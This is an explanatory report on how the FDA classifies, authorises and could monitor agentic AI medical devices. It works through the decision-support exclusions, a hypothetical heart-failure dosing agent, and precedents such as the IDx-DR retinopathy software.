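# FDA authorisation and post-market monitoring of agentic AI medical devices

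## What the FDA regulates and what makes an AI system agentic

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and it sets duties that last as long as those devices are in use. Software can be a medical device. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices that contain artificial intelligence (AI), most of them tools that analyse medical images. Developers are now building software that converses with a patient, looks things up in a health record and carries out several steps of care in a row. Such software is called agentic AI, or an agent.

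The FDA has no separate rule for agents, so the general device rules apply to them, though sometimes awkwardly. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked the public how it should regulate devices that rely on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. Agents are one of the paper's topics.

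### Intended use comes first

The FDA regulates devices rather than AI as such. Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is broadly a device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The agency infers this intent from what the manufacturer says or shows about the product.

Two products can therefore use the same model even though only one of them is a medical device. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, explains how this can happen. A foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model that can serve many tasks, is typically not a device because its developer does not offer it for a medical purpose. If another company adapts that model to find tumour tissue on a biopsy image, or to run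 a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report, the resulting product may well be a device. Software that writes up a consultation or seeks an insurer's approval for a treatment is generally not a device.

Companies pay close attention to which products the FDA regulates. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations. The company said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the site that most generative AI tools on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Congress has also excluded some software that supports a clinician's judgement from FDA device regulation, using a four-part test that is important for agents.

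Generative AI makes this approach harder to apply. FDA staff wrote that if the limits of a product's outputs are unclear, it becomes hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use, and that without a well-defined intended use the agency may struggle to classify the device or determine which requirements apply. The rest of the regulatory process depends on these decisions.

### Three risk classes, three routes to market

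The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk: low (class I), moderate (class II) and high (class III). All three must meet general controls, such as registering with the FDA, keeping a quality management system (documented processes for design, complaints and correction) and reporting certain harms. Class II devices may also be subject to special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular test or label warning. Most class I devices and some class II devices reach the market without premarket review. There are three main routes to market for the rest, and this report uses "authorisation" to mean success on any of them.

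A company seeking 510(k) clearance must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both devices must share an intended use. Their technology may differ, but only if the new design does not raise safety or effectiveness questions that the predicate did not. The FDA usually decides within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's survey, gives a median of 142 days from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025.

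De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The company has to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. A successful request creates a new device type, and later companies can use the first device as their predicate.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for class III devices, for which general and special controls are not enough. The manufacturer must show directly, normally with clinical data, that the device is safe and effective.

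Almost all AI devices have taken the 510(k) route. IntuitionLabs counted 1,553 entries on the FDA's list with a 510(k) number, 40 with a De Novo number and 21 with a PMA number. An agent's maker may find the 510(k) route harder, because it requires showing substantial equivalence to a legally marketed device, and there may not be a comparable one.

### From classifier to agent

A program that reads one CT scan of the head and flags a suspected bleed takes input in a fixed format and returns one of a few values. It will generally return the same answer if it is given the same scan twice. A tester can run it on a thousand scans with known diagnoses and count the mistakes, and in ordinary use a radiologist looks at the scan anyway.

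A hypothetical program looks after people with high blood pressure between appointments. Patients can type anything to it. For one patient, it asks a follow-up question, retrieves the medication list, passes the patient's home readings to a dosing calculator, changes the prescription, orders a blood test and books a visit. The program chooses this sequence itself and would choose a different one for another patient.

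Software like this is an agent in the sense that matters for device regulation because it is built on a generative model and plans and carries out a series of steps, often using outside tools, with limited human review between them. The FDA's description is a little looser. It covers systems that can autonomously plan and execute multi-step tasks or use external tools, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington. The FDA adds that some agentic systems may not be devices.

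The blood-pressure agent differs from the scan reader in several ways, each of which makes the agent harder to regulate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary of the discussion paper, lists most of these differences.

The input is open-ended. Free text, laboratory values and a patient's own account of the problem can arrive in combinations that never came up during development, and no test set can cover them all. The output can also vary for identical inputs, so one correct answer in testing is weaker evidence than it would be for the scan reader. Generative models also hallucinate, meaning they produce false content that can look authentic.

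An error in an early step can affect the steps that follow. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and neither the agent nor anyone else catches them, it would complete a five-step task without error about 90% of the time (0.98 to the fifth power) and a ten-step task about 82% of the time. Real agents will not match these figures exactly, because some detect and correct their own errors while others build on them. Testing each step alone would therefore not show how the whole sequence behaves.

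An agent may call other people's software, such as a calculator or record system, which may change without the agent manufacturer's knowledge. FDA staff noted that generative products may query models that are not themselves medical devices. The agent's developer can also alter its prompt, document retrieval method or guardrails (filters that block unsafe outputs), and the supplier of the foundation model can replace that model.

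Human review is the last difference and probably the most important for patients. A clinician who reads every output of a classifier has a chance to stop a bad one. With an agent, the clinician may not get that chance until the agent has finished a series of actions, or until after a prescription has gone to the pharmacy.

An AI system can be autonomous without being an agent. IntuitionLabs describes LumineticsCore, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. It is not an agent, because it does only one job on one kind of input. Software that plans a whole course of follow-up is an agent, even if a nurse must approve each batch of actions.

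### How many AI devices there are, and how few are generative

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. IntuitionLabs reports that the list had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June. The oldest entry is PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears, which received premarket approval in 1995. The list has 42 decisions from the two decades to the end of 2015, compared with 235 from 2024 and 335 from 2025. Radiology accounts for 135 of the 181 decisions from the first half of 2026.

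The total is a minimum, since the list may not include every device. FDA staff compile it by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, so they can miss a device whose summary doesn't use those terms. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive.

After the discussion paper came out, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (the FDA's parent department), told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. In its earlier report on the paper, MedTech Dive had written only that most authorised AI devices do not incorporate generative AI. Jamison's statement depends on the FDA's definition of a GenAI-enabled device, which requires generative AI to be integral to the output or functionality, so a product with a chatbot attached to a conventional algorithm might not qualify.

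A device built on a foundation model is not necessarily generative. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* found two cleared devices whose makers explicitly say they use foundation models. Both are triage tools from Aidoc, cleared in early 2026. Triage software separates urgent cases from the rest, which is a classification task whatever model it uses. The paper identified another dozen devices built on foundation models from their architecture or by inference. In a 2025 version of its device list page, the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models so that users can recognise them.

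Patients already use some generative AI products that the FDA has not authorised. The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot exempts companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Which documents bind anyone

Rules and proposals about AI devices come in documents of very different legal weight, and news coverage often runs them together.

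| Document | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binds companies and the FDA; only Congress can change it | The definition of a device in section 201(h) |
| Regulation or classification order | Binds companies; the FDA issues it under powers from a statute | The Quality Management System Regulation; special controls for one device type |
| Final guidance | Binds nobody; gives the FDA's current view of how to meet the law | The December 2024 guidance on planned changes to AI devices |
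| Draft guidance | Binds nobody; gives a proposed view, for comment | The January 2025 draft on AI devices over their lifecycle |
| Discussion paper | Binds nobody; proposes nothing | The August 2026 paper on generative AI |

Final guidance matters more in practice than the table implies. A company may satisfy the law in another way, but it then has to persuade reviewers who work from the guidance.

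The FDA tends to make binding rules on AI one device type at a time. *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's news log, records a classification in June for machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images and one in September for machine-learning software that issues cardiovascular notifications. An agent authorised through De Novo would also get its own classification, with special controls that later devices of its type would have to meet.

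### From the 2019 discussion paper to the 2026 one

The FDA has been through this cycle once before, with AI software that changes after it reaches the market. It published a discussion paper on such software in 2019 and an action plan in January 2021. According to Covington's lawyers, the FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans, which list changes a manufacturer may later make without a new submission, as early as 2020, but Congress gave these plans a statutory basis only in December 2022. The FDA issued draft guidance on the plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024, more than five years after the discussion paper.

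The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The meeting's staff briefing defined a GenAI-enabled device and described the concern about unbounded intended use. It also committed the agency to developing approaches under its current powers while exploring options that may require new powers. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI in digital mental health devices.

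The Digital Health Center of Excellence, part of the FDA's device centre, then issued the August 2026 paper. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions in it, covering risk, premarket evaluation, postmarket monitoring, confidential files on foundation models, and agents. Covington's lawyers say many stakeholders had expected draft guidance instead.

The FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not propose or implement any policy change, and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. A manufacturer preparing an application for an agent today therefore cannot rely on it, nor can an FDA reviewer require the manufacturer to follow it.

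The last and most important disclaimer is that the paper is not meant to address whether the approaches it discusses fall within the FDA's existing legal authority or would need new authority. Arnold & Porter's lawyers call this an unanswered question. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, says the suggestions about design and premarket testing appear to fit existing processes, while the ideas for control after marketing may require new powers. That split seems plausible, and it matters most for agents, because much of the assurance about them would have to come from monitoring them in use. In late October a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

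Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions. By then the FDA had already set its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. They include finalising the January 2025 lifecycle draft and writing a draft on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The priority lists contain seven final documents and one draft, on generative AI.

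These lists show what the FDA intends to publish, but it does not always keep to them. For example, one of the seven final documents is carried over from the year before. A draft would also still have to be finalised, which took 20 months for the guidance on change plans. At that pace, a generative AI draft published in September 2027 would become final around May 2029.

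## When an agent's function counts as a medical device

The legal test for a medical device applies to each software function separately, so an agent can combine functions that the FDA regulates with functions that it does not. If an agent books appointments and sets drug doses, the dosing may be a device function even though the booking is not. A developer therefore has to check each of the agent's functions against the device definition, then against the exclusions that Congress wrote for software.

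### The definition and the software exclusions

The definition of a device in section 201(h), as reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, requires a medical purpose and leaves out products that work mainly through chemical action in the body or through metabolism. This exclusion covers most drugs but doesn't affect software. The definition's last sentence matters more for agents because it leaves out any software function that section 520(o) excludes.

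Congress added section 520(o) through the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. Winston & Strawn's *FDA Conforms Regulations to Exclude Certain Software Functions*, a law firm's summary, lists five kinds of excluded function:

- administrative support of a health care facility, such as scheduling and billing;
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function is unrelated to any disease;
- serving as an electronic patient record, to the extent that the record is the equivalent of a paper chart;
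- transferring, storing, converting or displaying test results and other device data, unless the software is meant to interpret or analyse them;
- supporting a health professional's clinical decisions, on certain conditions.

For most of the clinical work an agent might do, the only exclusion that could apply is the one for decision support. A function must meet all four criteria for that exclusion. Even then, the exclusion does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for class III. After giving notice and taking comments, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can also withdraw it from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

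### The four criteria for decision support

The criteria are statute. The agency's current reading of them is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document.

The first requirement for qualifying is that the function does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body. The FDA takes "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, which includes an electrocardiogram trace or a run of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, but not a single laboratory glucose result. The agency accepts that sampling falls on a continuum from single to continuous, and it marks the boundary only with examples. Software that uses a lung patient's average daily step count can qualify, but software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate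 readings cannot.

To be excluded from the device definition, a function must also display, analyse or print medical information about the patient or general medical information, such as clinical guidelines. Symptoms, discharge summaries and many test results count as medical information. A radiologist's written report also counts, but the scan behind it does not, so an agent that processes the images cannot be excluded, even though one that works from the notes can be. The FDA would also treat software as a device if it made a specific diagnostic recommendation from information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources. An agent that searches the open web could therefore count as a device.

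Next, the function must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It may list treatment options, ranked or unranked, or next steps after a hospital stay. In the FDA's view, a function fails this criterion if it produces a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive, or if its maker intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language who the intended users and patients are, what the input data are, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should also flag missing information, such as a test result. AI can qualify in principle, since the FDA lists AI and machine-learning techniques among the approaches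 a developer might describe. But the agency also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because it is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when there is no time to check.

One of the FDA's worked examples shows how strict the independent review requirement can be. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the clinician. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, its use is not urgent, and the user has enough time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA still considers it a device because the clinician cannot see which inputs the software considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

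Developers of generative models will find the last of those hard to supply, because a model can write a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it arrived at its answer. The FDA allows other approaches if they let the clinician review the basis for a suggestion. An agent that ties each suggestion to a named guideline and to the patient's own values would have a better case, because the clinician could check the suggestion without having to understand the model.

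### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022. Akin Gump's law firm alert *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) reported that the agency had significantly narrowed the exclusion compared with its 2019 draft and had left out software that supports time-critical decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, one of whom now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that some of the FDA's conditions had no clear basis in the statute.

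The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called this unusual for changes of this size.

The FDA still considers software that gives one answer instead of a list to be a device, because a specific output fails the recommendation criterion. The more useful change for developers is that the agency now does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, and software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway.

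The FDA gives no general test for when only one option is appropriate. In one example it refers to a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", a fairly strict standard. The antibiotic example looks looser, since doctors can often choose among several suitable drugs.

Software for urgent decisions still fails the FDA's criteria. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the agency no longer considers time-critical use under the recommendation criterion but still considers it under the independent review criterion, and a function must meet every criterion. Urgent software also does not qualify for the new leniency for single answers, which covers only functions that meet all the other criteria. For example, the leniency can cover software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular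 events, but not a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

### Software that acts or advises patients

The decision support exclusion assumes that a professional receives a recommendation, can check it and then decides. An agent that changes a prescription on its own makes no recommendation. It replaces the clinician's judgement at that step, and the clinician cannot review its reasoning before the change takes effect. It is hard to see how such a function could satisfy the exclusion's criteria, but this is an inference from the criteria, because none of the FDA's worked examples involves software that places an order or alters a prescription by itself.

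Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, says an agent's function would meet the device definition if, for example, it controlled another medical device or took clinically significant action. Care coordination, clinical documentation, patient outreach and workflow support may fall outside the definition. These labels are broad, and "patient outreach" could mean anything from a reminder to a change of treatment. Covington's lawyers point out that the FDA does not say which generative AI functions are devices, although many developers need to know that first.

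Software that advises patients is a clearer case. The FDA states that software which supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers, rather than health professionals, meets the definition of a device. One example is software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from food, blood sugar and planned activity. It counts as a device because the user is not a professional and the decision is time-critical.

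Not every health app for patients needs authorisation, because the FDA leaves many low-risk functions alone under other policies. An archived U.S. government page from June 2022 lists some of them, including software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor.

### Enforcement discretion and mixed products

Under enforcement discretion, the FDA does not intend to enforce some or all of the device requirements against a function, even though the function is legally a device. For a company, the practical result can look the same as exclusion, since neither kind of function goes through premarket review. The company's legal position is weaker under enforcement discretion, however, because the FDA can revise that policy with a new guidance document, whereas Congress itself put excluded functions outside the definition of a device.

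A company can also lose enforcement discretion by changing its product. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce the requirements against software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, if a professional reviews and finalises the plan. If the same software also analyses a PET scan (a type of medical image), it remains subject to oversight. Giving an agent access to one more tool can be a small engineering change, but an agent that gains the ability to open scans could move from one legal category to the other even if its advertised purpose stays the same.

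Many agents will contain both device and non-device functions. Under section 520(o)(2), the FDA may not regulate a non-device function as a device, but it may consider how that function affects the device function when assessing the device function's safety and effectiveness. The agency's guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* sets out how it applies this approach. An appointment scheduler that has no effect on a dosing function would attract little attention from the FDA. But if the dosing function relies on a record summary, the summary could affect every dose, and an FDA reviewer could ask how the manufacturer knows that it is accurate.

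### A heart-failure agent

Suppose a cardiology clinic uses an agent to look after patients with heart failure at home. Heart failure can make the body retain fluid, so a rise in weight over a few days may be an early sign that the condition is worsening. Diuretics remove the fluid, but too high a dose can lower blood pressure, strain the kidneys and disturb potassium levels. Each morning the agent reads the patient's weight and blood pressure from a home scale and cuff. It messages the patient, summarises the medical record, orders blood tests and adjusts the diuretic dose. A clinician has set the allowed dose range but does not approve each adjustment.

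| Function | Likely status | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Reads home weight and blood pressure | Not a device if it only passes the readings on; a device if it interprets them to detect worsening | Fairly clear |
| Messages the patient | Not a device for appointments; a device for treatment advice | Depends on the message |
| Summarises the record | Not a device if a clinician reads the summary and can check it | Uncertain if the agent itself acts on the summary |
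| Orders blood tests | Probably a device if the agent decides when a test is needed | Uncertain |
| Adjusts the diuretic dose | Device | Clear |

Passing the morning readings to the clinic is data transfer, which Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion doesn't cover software that interprets the readings, as the agent must do to work. It is less clear whether a week of daily weights is a "pattern". The weights are repeated measurements, and the FDA's reassurance about routine vital signs refers to readings taken at separate clinical encounters, not at home.

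One of the FDA's examples is very close to this case, though. The software helps professionals manage heart failure by analysing data such as daily heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure to predict hospital admission. The FDA calls it a device because it gives a specific output and supports time-critical decisions. The agency does not object to the data, and it tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it isn't said to fail. Daily readings are therefore probably acceptable inputs, but the agent's interpretation of them would still be a device function if it is meant to catch patients who are getting worse.

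Whether the messages are a device function depends on their content. An appointment reminder is administrative. Telling the patient to take a second tablet because of a two-kilogram weight gain is treatment advice, and so a device function. The lifestyle exclusion does not cover advice to eat less salt when that advice is meant to help manage a disease. Since a generative model composes its messages freely, the developer cannot classify this function from a list of approved texts unless it restricts the model to that list. Hall Render's lawyers advise companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs as well as its stated purpose.

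The FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can qualify as non-device decision support. An agent's summary of the patient record probably qualifies if a cardiologist reads it and can trace each statement to the record. The separate exclusion for electronic records fits less well. According to the FDA's online guide, it requires, among other things, that health professionals or people under their supervision created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, and it does not cover software meant to interpret or analyse records for treatment. Generating a summary involves choosing what matters, which is arguably analysis. If the agent uses the summary to set a dose, no professional receives the information, and the summary would be better understood as part of the dosing function.

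Ordering blood tests is the hardest of the five functions to classify. Software that reminds a clinician to order a test is on the FDA's non-device list. If a clinician has decided that every dose change should be followed by a potassium test a week later, and the agent only sends the order, the developer can argue that the clinician has already made the medical decision and the software is just doing the paperwork. An agent that decides for itself that a patient needs a test today is making a diagnostic decision in the clinician's place, which is probably a device function. The FDA has published no example of either case.

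Adjusting the dose is treatment of a disease, and none of the exclusions covers it. The clinician's range limits the harm a bad decision could do, which matters for the agent's risk, but the agent still chooses the dose and puts it into effect. (Whether it is also practising medicine is a matter for state law.)

The developer could redesign this function so that the agent proposes a dose and a nurse reviews and approves it. If the agent offered several doses with reasons, it might be non-device decision support. If it offered only one, the developer would need enforcement discretion, and the range could be a problem because it implies that more than one dose is acceptable. The developer would also have to show that the decision is not time-critical, which is difficult given how the FDA classified the software for predicting heart-failure admissions.

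### Avoiding regulation through wording

Because the test depends heavily on intended use, a developer might hope to avoid device status through careful wording. It could call the agent's advice educational, drop words like "recommend", and end each message by telling the patient to talk to a doctor.

Existing rules limit this tactic. Intended use means the objective intent of those responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA says that the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can show that intent, as can anything the company writes. A company would find it difficult to present the heart-failure agent as educational when the agent's designers have allowed it to change prescriptions.

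The FDA went further in the discussion paper, describing directiveness, meaning how strongly an output pushes the user towards an action, as a continuum. According to Hall Render's lawyers, an output can become more directive by being more specific, personal or action-oriented, whatever verbs it uses. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reports the FDA's position that directiveness depends on an output's substance and that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an action-directing output less directive.

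Other readers of the paper describe this position as less settled. Hall Render writes that the disclaimer "may not" make a difference, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency is still considering the matter. The firmer reading makes more sense, because a patient whom an agent tells to double a diuretic dose receives the same instruction with or without the disclaimer. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the FDA's point correct, though this industry submission otherwise asks for flexibility. The Chamber objects that the agency has said what does not make an output less directive without giving clear criteria for what does. It also warns that sharp category lines would encourage manufacturers to design around the lines instead of around the actual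 risk.

However, the FDA's response does not fully answer the objection. Its comments on directiveness concern the level of risk of a function that is already a device, which is one part of the framework it put forward for discussion for assessing such products. Whether a function is a device still depends on sections 201(h) and 520(o), and Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that the discussion paper leaves the decision support policy unchanged. Each of the four criteria also depends on what the software is intended to do, so a company's claims will still matter to some extent.

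The loophole is probably widest for general-purpose products. A company that sells a heart-failure agent to cardiology clinics has declared a medical purpose, but one that sells a general assistant may have made no medical claim, even if a patient then connects the assistant to a bathroom scale and a pharmacy account. The FDA could point to the assistant's design, but it would have to argue that features with many uses are evidence of a medical purpose.

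## Routes to authorisation and the precedents for autonomous devices

The heart-failure agent adjusts a drug dose, so its developer needs FDA authorisation before selling it. By law, a new device starts in class III, the highest-risk class, whatever its actual risk, and needs premarket approval (PMA). It leaves class III if the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a suitable device already legally on the market, called a predicate, or reclassifies it through a De Novo request. The developer therefore starts by looking for a predicate.

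### The substantial equivalence test

A 510(k) review compares a new device with a predicate, so the applicant can rely on what the FDA has already concluded about the predicate. The FDA's final guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains how reviewers apply the test in section 513(i) of the statute.

The reviewer first checks that the two devices have the same intended use, which here means their general purpose. The diseases and patients named on the label can differ, unless the difference raises safety or effectiveness questions that make the comparison meaningless. In one FDA example, the agency had cleared a surgical tool for destroying heart tissue, and the maker then proposed it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The FDA decided this was a new intended use that needed a PMA, because the treatment requires a much more extensive pattern of scars, with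 more risk of damage to the heart, and only a clinical study could show whether it worked.

The reviewer then compares the device's technology with the predicate's. If the design or other features differ significantly, the reviewer asks whether the difference raises a significant question of safety or effectiveness that did not apply to the predicate. A laser for dissecting embryos fails this step when the predicate is a mechanical cutter, because the laser produces heat that might harm the embryo and the cutter does not. If the new technology raises no such question, the company must still show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

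A company whose submission fails only for lack of data can resubmit with more. But if the device has a new intended use or raises a different question of safety, the company cannot rely on that predicate, whatever the test results. The FDA described both findings as rare in 2014, although companies with no plausible predicate may not have tried this route.

### How an agent would fare

The heart-failure developer might name as its predicate a cleared calculator that clinicians use to work out drug doses. The agent would move dosing out of the clinic, make it daily, and take over a decision that the calculator left to a clinician. The FDA looks closely at devices that move from hospital to home or from periodic to continuous monitoring, and it could well consider these changes a new intended use.

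The technology is a bigger obstacle. In their 2024 briefing on generative AI, FDA staff thought that a generative device with the same intended use as a non-generative predicate would likely count as technologically different and raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A language model, for instance, can invent a blood pressure reading, which a dose calculator cannot do. The briefing is not guidance and "likely" allows for exceptions, but a developer would be unwise to count on one.

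A developer might instead try to build its case from several cleared products. The FDA rejects a "split predicate", in which a company borrows the intended use of one device and the technology of another that has a different use. It does accept some combinations, such as a monitor that takes several vital signs, if each measurement has a predicate and none interferes with the others. An agent would probably not meet these conditions even if the FDA had cleared every part separately, because its parts depend on each other by design. A patient's reply can change the dose, and the dose can change the next message.

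The FDA normally determines a device's intended use from its proposed label, but the statute allows it to attach limitations to a clearance if people are reasonably likely to use the device for something else and could be harmed as a result. Software that accepts any typed question is likely to be used in other ways, so the developer would want evidence that the agent declines requests outside its intended use, as well as a careful label.

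An agent has a better chance of authorisation if its generative model plays no part in the medical decision. For example, UpDoc, insulin software cleared in December 2025, uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed algorithm to calculate the dose, according to the law firm Steptoe.

### When there is no predicate

Since 2012, a company whose device has no predicate has been able to request De Novo classification without first filing a 510(k) and having the FDA reject it. The device qualifies for De Novo if special controls could manage its risks; otherwise it needs a PMA.

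An agent that adjusts one drug within a clinician's limits might qualify for De Novo, because the FDA could specify how to test the dosing and what should happen at the limits. Such controls are harder to imagine for an agent that manages any illness a patient has. A PMA would not remove that difficulty, because the applicant would still have to define the conditions of use and show that the agent is safe and effective under them.

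Special controls can also apply after a device goes on sale. The statute's examples include postmarket surveillance and patient registries. FDA staff suggested in 2024 that controls for generative devices could require performance monitoring, or a notification when a device is not working as intended. The FDA writes the controls into the regulation for the new device type, so they also bind later products that use the 510(k) route.

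### The 2018 retinopathy decision

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is software that checks photographs taken in a primary care clinic for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Its developer, IDx, filed a De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later, on 11 April. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, shows how much evidence the agency wanted before it let software give a result without a specialist checking the image.

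The software uses two photographs of each eye, all from one model of camera. It returns one of two results: the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the patient does not and should return in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If the photographs are too poor for a result, the clinic should retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist, according to the label.

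To test the software, IDx enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had eye symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. After the software gave its result, a professional photographer took more detailed images with different equipment. Three expert readers graded these images without seeing the software's result. The University of Iowa (2018) described the trial as the first to prospectively assess the safety of an autonomous AI system in patient care.

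The company could fully analyse the results of 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. Sensitivity did so narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval, from 81.9% to 92.9%, extended below the target. Another 35 participants had no complete expert grading. If all of them had had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

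The software missed 25 people with the disease. The FDA accepted this partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings could catch missed cases, and partly because the label told patients to see an eye specialist as usual. The developer of the heart-failure agent could not make the same argument, since a wrong diuretic dose can harm a patient within days.

IDx also tested repeatability by having operators photograph 24 people ten times each. The software gave 23 of them the same answer every time it produced a result, and gave the other person one answer out of ten that differed from the rest. Repeatability is easy to score when there are only two possible answers. With an agent, someone would have to judge each pair of differently worded messages, because both might be equally good advice or one might leave out a crucial warning.

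### Special controls in operation

The FDA made IDx-DR the first "retinal diagnostic software device", a class II type. The special controls for the type require:

- software documentation based on a hazard analysis, with a full technical description of the algorithm and a process for managing cybersecurity weaknesses;
- clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under expected conditions of use, including how far results vary with the operator and the camera;
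- a training programme for operators, and a test of whether it works;
- a protocol that sets out how large a technical change would have to be to affect safety or effectiveness significantly;
- labelling that reports the clinical results and warns that the software provides only a screening diagnosis.

The maker of a generative agent would struggle with the first requirement. If another company supplies the foundation model, the manufacturer may not be able to find out how that company trained it or on what data. None of the controls requires a manufacturer to keep measuring accuracy in clinics after launch. This omission may be defensible for software with two possible answers, but FDA staff have said that monitoring after launch may be particularly important for generative devices, because nobody can test every input beforehand.

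The first De Novo made authorisation much easier for the products that followed. The FDA cleared an update to IDx-DR in June 2021 without new clinical data, according to Innolitics. For the next version, cleared in June 2022, the company reused data from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. In November 2022 the FDA cleared Aeye Health's competing product, AEYE-DS, under the same device type and special controls as IDx-DR, according to another Innolitics record.

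An agent's developer could not reuse a trial so easily. A new version of image-analysis software can be tested on the photographs from an old trial, but a new version of an agent may ask patients questions that they were not asked in the old trial.

### Automated insulin dosing

Insulin controllers are a closer precedent for autonomous treatment. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump without anyone approving each change. Most of these systems are called hybrids because the user still has to enter meals. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness within hours, so a wrong dose can cause harm far sooner than a missed case of retinopathy.

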